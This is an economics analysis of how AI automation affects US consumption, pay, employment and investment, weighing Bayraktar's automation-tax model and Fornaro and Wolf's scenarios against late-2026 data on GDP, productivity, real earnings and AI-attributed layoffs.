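| Tax per unit of automation | Automation index | Revenue | Paid to households | Consumption |
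|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.526 | 0 | 0 | 0.609 |
| 0.10 | 0.393 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.763 |
| 0.20 | 0.284 | 0.057 | 0.048 | 0.891 |
| 0.589 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.246 |

A tax of 0.589 stops all automation, so it raises no revenue. Consumption is still highest at this rate because capital no longer wears out early and more people keep their skills. At a tax of 0.10, consumption rises by 0.154, almost five times what households receive from the government. The benefit comes mainly from discouraging automation that is harmful in this calibration, so a government could not use the tax both to end displacement and to give displaced workers a lasting source of income.

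How the government distributes the tax revenue matters a great deal to poor households but has little effect on total consumption. At a tax of 0.20, an equal payment gives each household 0.048. If the government instead directs the money to people with low wealth and low pay, poor low-skilled households receive 0.112, about two fifths of what they consumed before the tax, and rich high-skilled households receive 0.004. Total consumption is 0.899 with targeted payments and 0.891 with equal payments.

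Equal payments can also shrink the capital stock. With a tax of 0.10, capital falls from 2.036 to 1.991 if everyone receives the same amount, but rises to 2.102 if payments are proportional to wages. Households probably have less reason to save against a loss of skill when they receive a guaranteed payment, but not when the payment shrinks with their wages.

In the growth case, a tax high enough to stop automation would cut consumption by 15% and capital by 39%. A government would therefore need to know which case it was in before choosing the tax. Bayraktar offers a calculation for the United States meant to help with this.

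### Is the United States near the boundary?

The calculation asks whether slightly more automation would raise or lower a combined score for household consumption and the wages of workers exposed to AI. For each dollar that AI adds to the value of capital, Bayraktar adds up three numbers:

0.0164 + 0.005 − 0.025 = −0.0036

The 0.0164 is owners' extra spending, the 1.6 cents in the earlier table. Bayraktar gives the richest tenth 87.4% of the gain and an MPC of 0.8 cents, and everyone else 12.6% and an MPC of 7.5 cents:

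0.874 × 0.008 + 0.126 × 0.075 = 0.0164

The 0.005 is a general rise in labour income, and the 0.025 is the loss of wages among exposed workers. The total is slightly negative, so Bayraktar describes the economy as "close to the boundary" and a little on the adverse side.

Only the first number comes from data. Bayraktar chose the other two because nobody has yet measured how AI changes these incomes across the economy, and says they are not estimates. Even the first number combines MPCs for people grouped by income with shareholdings for people grouped by wealth.

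The wage loss also enters the sum in an unusual way, as lost pay multiplied by a political weight rather than as a fall in consumption. Bayraktar sets the weight at 1, so a dollar of exposed workers' wages counts as much as a dollar of anyone's consumption. With a weight of zero, the total is +0.0214. If the term instead represented these workers' lost spending, the total would be negative only if they cut spending by more than 86 cents for each dollar of lost pay. If they cut it by 65 cents, the figure Beach and colleagues estimate for all households, the total would be about +0.005.

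The next table gives the result under other assumptions. The ranges in the second to fourth rows are Bayraktar's, and the remaining alternatives come from applying the paper's formula to other values.

| Assumption | Result per dollar of AI gains |
|---|---|
| Bayraktar's baseline | −0.0036 |
| Exposed workers lose between 0.035 and 0.015 | −0.0136 to +0.0064 |
| Labour income in general rises by between 0 and 0.015 | −0.0086 to +0.0064 |
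| Both ranges together | −0.0186 to +0.0164 |
| No political weight on exposed workers' wages | +0.0214 |
| Consumption weighted at 0.6, as in the paper's main model | −0.0121 |
| MPC out of share wealth of 1 cent | −0.0100 |
| MPC out of share wealth of 5 cents | +0.0300 |

The total changes sign within each of Bayraktar's ranges, and its sign also depends on who owns shares. With everything else at the baseline, the total would reach zero if households outside the richest tenth owned about 18% of shares instead of 12.6%. In 2002, the middle group alone owned more than 18%.

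The dollar in the calculation has to be a dollar of share value, not of yearly profit. If shares are valued at 20 times yearly profit, that dollar represents 5 cents of profit a year, so the assumed wage loss of 2.5 cents is half the profit that AI creates, which is a substantial loss to assume without evidence. If the dollar were a year's profit expected to continue, owners would spend about 33 cents more each year, as in the earlier example, and the assumed wage changes would hardly affect the answer.

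The score measures the effect of a small increase in automation, so it is also zero when a successful economy has already automated exactly as much as the score favours. Further automation would then bring no gain, but the automation already in place could still have made households much richer. A result near zero therefore does not necessarily place the economy midway between the adverse case and the growth case.

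Bayraktar checks the method against history and reports that it gives the expected sign for electrification, industrial robots and current AI. The check is weak because Bayraktar chose the electrification inputs to reflect what historians already believe, and the expected answer for current AI comes from the calculation being tested. The robot result does use measured losses of wages and jobs, but it leaves out any gain to owners, so it could only have been negative.

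Bayraktar nonetheless proposes a policy that would take effect when the score turns negative. Large companies would pay a surcharge on unusually high profits from AI, and the government would give the money to low-wealth workers in exposed occupations. Because the inputs are so uncertain, a revised MPC estimate could switch the surcharge on or off even if nothing in the economy had changed.

The proposed surcharge also differs from the tax in the experiments, although Bayraktar treats the two as equivalent. The experiments tax each unit of automation, which makes firms automate less. A tax that takes a fixed fraction of profit does not change the most profitable level of automation, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. It would redistribute income without preventing the losses, and in the adverse case it could redistribute at most 0.023, which is all of the automation rents.

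## Whether productivity gains are outrunning displacement

Even if shareholders spend little of their new income, workers can still gain from automation, provided that output per hour rises faster than labour's share of it falls. For small changes,

growth in real hourly pay = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour share

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In that quarter, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, which is all income earned in producing GDP (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026). With productivity growing at that rate, real pay rises as long as labour's share of income falls by less than about one percentage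 point a year.

By this test, productivity gains have long been well ahead of displacement. The labour share that Cho and Williams use has fallen by 5 to 10 percentage points since 2000, or 0.2 to 0.4 points a year. For average pay to decline, AI would have to make the share fall much faster without raising productivity growth.

### What each outcome predicts

The table compares the long-run predictions. The first column uses Fornaro and Wolf's slump, the middle column uses Bayraktar's adverse case, and the last column uses Fornaro and Wolf's economy at full employment. The percentages are calculated from the two papers' equations and results.

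| | Spending shortfall | Lower consumption at full employment | Productivity-led capital growth | Same direction in all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −7% | −22% | +7% to +10% | No |
| Output per hour | +7% | About +55% | +7% to +10% | Yes |
| Investment, share of output | 29% to 31% | 11% to 36% | 29% to 31–33% | Yes |
| Total consumption | −10% | −51% | +3% to +5% | No |
| Labour share | 60% to 57% | 64% to 55% | 60% to 57% | Yes |
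| Real pay | +1.4% for those still employed | −78% for low-skilled, +42% for high-skilled | +1.4% to +4.5%, after an initial fall | No |
| Employment | −13% | Full, but with far less paid work for the low-skilled | Full | No |

A falling labour share, heavy investment and rising output per hour are consistent with every scenario, although optimists often cite rising output per hour as evidence for their side. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, output per worker rises by 6.7% whether the economy slumps or booms, as long as the return on capital stays the same. Each worker has the same amount of machinery in both cases, but fewer people have jobs in the slump. In Bayraktar's adverse case, total paid work halves while output falls by less than a quarter. If the paper's "paid work" means hours, output per paid hour rises by about half even though the country is poorer.

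Productivity figures are therefore useful only alongside figures for total output, employment and pay.

### Growth, pay and jobs in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment, consumer spending and government spending all rose, while exports fell and imports grew. Combined consumer spending and private fixed investment, which exclude goods that firms produced but did not sell, grew at 5.8%, which is evidence against a shortage of customers.

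Growth in a single quarter can mislead. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. Most of the improvement between the second and third quarters of 2026 came from unsold inventories, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), which used the first official estimate of 3.4% growth. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites a forecast of 2.9% for the fourth quarter. Adjusted for inflation, household consumption did not grow in October, even though disposable income rose by 0.5%, according to BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026).

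The 2.1% rise in output per hour is close to the 2.2% annual average that BLS reported in March for the current business cycle, so productivity growth has not accelerated. Quarterly growth varies widely around that average, from an annual rate of 0.3% in the first quarter (Quartz, 2026) to 3.6% in the third (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). The government has raised its estimate of GDP since the third-quarter figure came out, so the next revision to that figure will probably be upward.

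Pay has grown more slowly than productivity. In the third quarter, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% and labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7%, which implies that hourly pay and benefits rose by about 2.9%. Consumer prices rose by 2.1%, so real hourly pay grew at an annual rate of only about 0.8%.

Real hourly earnings fell by about 0.8% over a full year. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0% in the 12 months to November, according to BLS data reproduced in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), while consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the 12 months to October. If automation alone explained the fall in real earnings, the equation at the start of the section implies that the labour share would have fallen by about 1.5 points in a year, several times its average annual decline since 2000. But tariffs and more expensive imports probably explain part of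 the fall in real earnings.

The 49.6% share should be read with similar care because gross domestic income also includes the income of the self-employed, taxes on production, and the money firms set aside to replace worn-out equipment. If AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete faster, employees' share of gross income falls even when owners are no better off.

Profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter and $384 billion in the second, both at annual rates. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a race to automate would reduce profits in competitive industries that automate heavily. The national total shows no such decline, although profits could have fallen in a few industries.

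The job market is weaker than GDP growth suggests. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Revisions lowered the job counts for September and October by another 78,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). With those revisions, job growth averaged 47,000 a month from September to November. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, but that rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. A slow loss of jobs might therefore show up first in the share of adults with a job, which was 59.3% in November.

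### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. In November 2026, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Cuts attributed to AI from January to November totaled 142,393, which was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

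Total layoffs fell even as AI-related layoffs grew. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). More than half of that decline came from government, where cuts fell by 92% from an exceptionally high level. Excluding government, cuts still fell by roughly a quarter.

Even if the AI total is accurate, it is small. If all 142,393 people had lost their jobs and were still looking for work, they would make up about 2% of the 6.9 million unemployed and account for less than 0.1 percentage points of the unemployment rate.

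The monthly figures are a poor measure of current displacement because they count plans, some of which stretch over years. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012, and Ohio led all states with 15,790. One long-term plan therefore probably accounts for much of the November jump.

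Employers also choose which reason to give for layoffs. A company with falling sales may tell investors it is becoming more efficient, and one that cuts staff to pay for data centres may cite AI before AI can do the work. Other companies may automate jobs and blame the economy. Employers attributed a third of November's cuts to market and economic conditions and 28% to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026), but the two reasons can overlap.

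The count also misses jobs that disappear without a layoff, such as when a firm stops hiring graduates or uses AI instead of replacing people who leave. Falling total layoffs therefore do not show that displacement is small, particularly when hiring is slow.

### Building AI and using it

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever rents its computers. An AI system that helps an insurer process more claims with the same staff adds to productivity. Construction raises demand at once, but only productivity gains can make up for lost wages in the long run.

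The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that data-centre building had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small compared with the amounts spent because most of the money goes on imports. Including the accompanying stock-market boom, the gain is about 0.6%. GDP rose by about 1.1% in the third quarter alone, an annual rate of 4.3%. Furman called the evidence that AI has raised productivity "debatable and not large".

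Productivity gains could be under way without showing clearly in the data. Aldasoro and colleagues report a median estimate of about 0.5 percentage points a year for AI's effect on total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs, including machines). Quarterly productivity growth rose by more than three points between the first and third quarters of 2026, so separating a half-point gain from ordinary variation would take years of data.

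Official figures may also understate the early gains. A firm that adopts AI often spends months retraining staff and reorganising its work, and statisticians record much of this effort as a cost rather than an investment. Measured productivity can therefore dip at first and rise later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. But productivity would also be weak at first if the technology were disappointing, so early weakness alone is not a reason to expect later gains.

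### What AI investment implies about expected productivity

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses investment spending to estimate the productivity gains that would justify it. The five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025. The paper's estimates, as reported in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, are $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027, or about 19% of all US private fixed investment.

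The model has two sectors, AI and the rest of the economy. Occasionally a boom makes AI production much more efficient, which raises the return on data centres. Firms build more until another data centre would add nothing to profit. They can raise money abroad, so the return investors require does not depend on how much the firms build. One can therefore infer from the size of the investment boom how large a productivity gain the firms expect.

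Suppose output in the AI sector equals its productivity multiplied by its capital to the power of 0.36. If productivity rises 2.7-fold and the required return stays the same, firms want about 4.7 times as much capital. An economist who observed only the increase in capital could reverse the calculation to infer the 2.7-fold rise in productivity.

Wachter and Wachter find that planned investment through 2027 implies a 2.7-fold productivity gain in the AI sector. They then assume a 50% chance of another equally large boom in each of 2029 and 2030.

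| Further booms by 2030 | Chance, if the two years are independent | AI sector's productivity, relative to before the first boom | Extra GDP growth by 2030 | AI share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2.7 times | 5 points | 8% |
| One | 50% | 7 times | Between 5 and 58 points | Between 8% and 39% |
| Two | 25% | 20 times | 58 points | 39% |

Expected long-run growth rises from 2% to about 7% a year, with a wide range of possible outcomes. Windfall Trust considers the case with a 5-percentage-point increase the most useful for decisions because it follows from existing investment plans, while the other cases depend on booms that have not happened. Adding five points to annual growth is still far more than Acemoglu's estimate of about 1% over a decade.

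The calculation measures what companies must believe for their spending to make sense, and those beliefs may be wrong. Windfall Trust notes that the companies could be overbuilding, or spending to keep rivals out of a market that only one can win. In either case, the paper overstates the gain.

Displacement also makes it harder to infer productivity gains from investment. In Fornaro and Wolf's model at full employment, the direct gain in output is only 0.6%, but owners expand the capital stock by about 15%, mostly because automation shifts income to them from workers. An economist who assumed that capital's share of income had stayed at 40% and attributed all the investment to higher productivity would infer that productivity had risen by almost 9%. High investment is therefore good evidence that companies expect AI to be profitable, but weaker evidence that it will make the whole economy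 much more productive.

### Whether workers find other jobs

The direct evidence on jobs is mixed. Aldasoro and colleagues found that employment in US sectors highly exposed to AI grew by about 0.8 percentage points less than in other sectors between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, taking account of sector size. They measured exposure by the share of data scientists on the payroll, which picks out industries such as technology that may have hired less for other reasons.

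They also found that unemployment rose by 0.75 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 in countries well prepared for AI, but stayed flat in less prepared ones. Preparedness measures a country's ability to use AI, not how many jobs AI has replaced. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that displacement has so far been limited, with early signs of it in places such as call centres. Many firms are neither hiring nor firing much while they work out what AI can do.

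According to Windfall Trust, the payments company Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs found that businesses adopting AI increased employment, including of junior staff. But growing businesses may be more likely to buy AI. Adopters may also take customers from competitors that then cut jobs, so total employment could fall even as adopters hire.

New companies may need fewer people. Rembrand Koning and Hyunjin Kim, also cited by Windfall Trust, found that AI-based start-ups in the Y Combinator investment programme had workforces 25% smaller than other start-ups, with fewer managers and entry-level staff. This effect does not appear in layoff counts because nobody loses a job when a start-up stays small, but it could leave fewer openings for people who have just finished their education or lost a job elsewhere.

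Entry-level jobs may also be changing rather than disappearing. The consultancy PwC found that in fields exposed to AI, these jobs were seven times more likely to require senior skills. That would help graduates who can learn those skills quickly and shut out those who would once have learned them on the job.

In a Wall Street Journal survey described by Windfall Trust, economists split almost evenly three ways over whether AI was already reducing employment. Furman judged the overall effect "small to zero". David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, expected effects within five to ten years.

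None of these comparisons follows the same people from the jobs they lost to the ones they found, so they cannot test Bayraktar's assumption about falling skills. A test would have to record displaced workers' occupations and pay for several years and compare these workers with similar ones whose jobs AI did not affect. A high re-employment rate would not be enough, because people like Citrini's product manager find work at far lower pay.

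A good new job might not last either. In a model by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, summarised by Windfall Trust, people produce data about a task whenever they do it, and AI learns from that data. Displaced workers move into tasks that machines cannot yet do, where wages initially hold up. But AI then learns to do those tasks too from the data the workers produce, so wages stagnate in the long run unless genuinely new tasks keep appearing. Early re-employment figures could therefore look reassuring even if the pessimistic outcome were still to come.

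### How far the data separate the outcomes

The table compares the latest US figures with the predictions. Several of the figures fit more than one outcome, partly because the early years of a boom can look different from its long run.

| US figure | Spending shortfall | Lower consumption at full employment | Productivity-led capital growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP up at an annual rate of 4.3% | Does not fit | Does not fit the long-run state | Fits |
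| Output per hour up 2.1% in a year | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Heavy AI investment | Fits the build-up | Fits | Fits |
| Employee pay at 49.6% of gross income | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Real hourly earnings down about 0.8% in a year | Does not fit | Fits for low-skilled workers | Fits the early years |
| Unemployment at 4.0% | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |

Like the data on inflation and interest rates, these figures are strong evidence against an AI-driven spending shortfall in the United States in 2026, but much weaker evidence about the future. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation with a lower limit on interest rates, the economy booms for about ten years before slumping, so a strong 2026 would be consistent with that path.

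The evidence for productivity-led growth is also incomplete. GDP is growing, but output per hour is rising no faster than its recent average, and most of AI's measurable contribution comes from construction and share prices. Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario would add only 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, too little to confirm or rule out from a single year's data. Their substantial scenario, in which GDP grows 5.4% a year, should be visible much sooner.

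Pay and hours over several years would be more informative than another quarter of strong GDP growth. In a productivity-led boom, real pay should recover as the new capital comes into use, and total hours should hold steady. If output per hour kept rising while real pay and total hours fell, displacement would be outrunning productivity gains.
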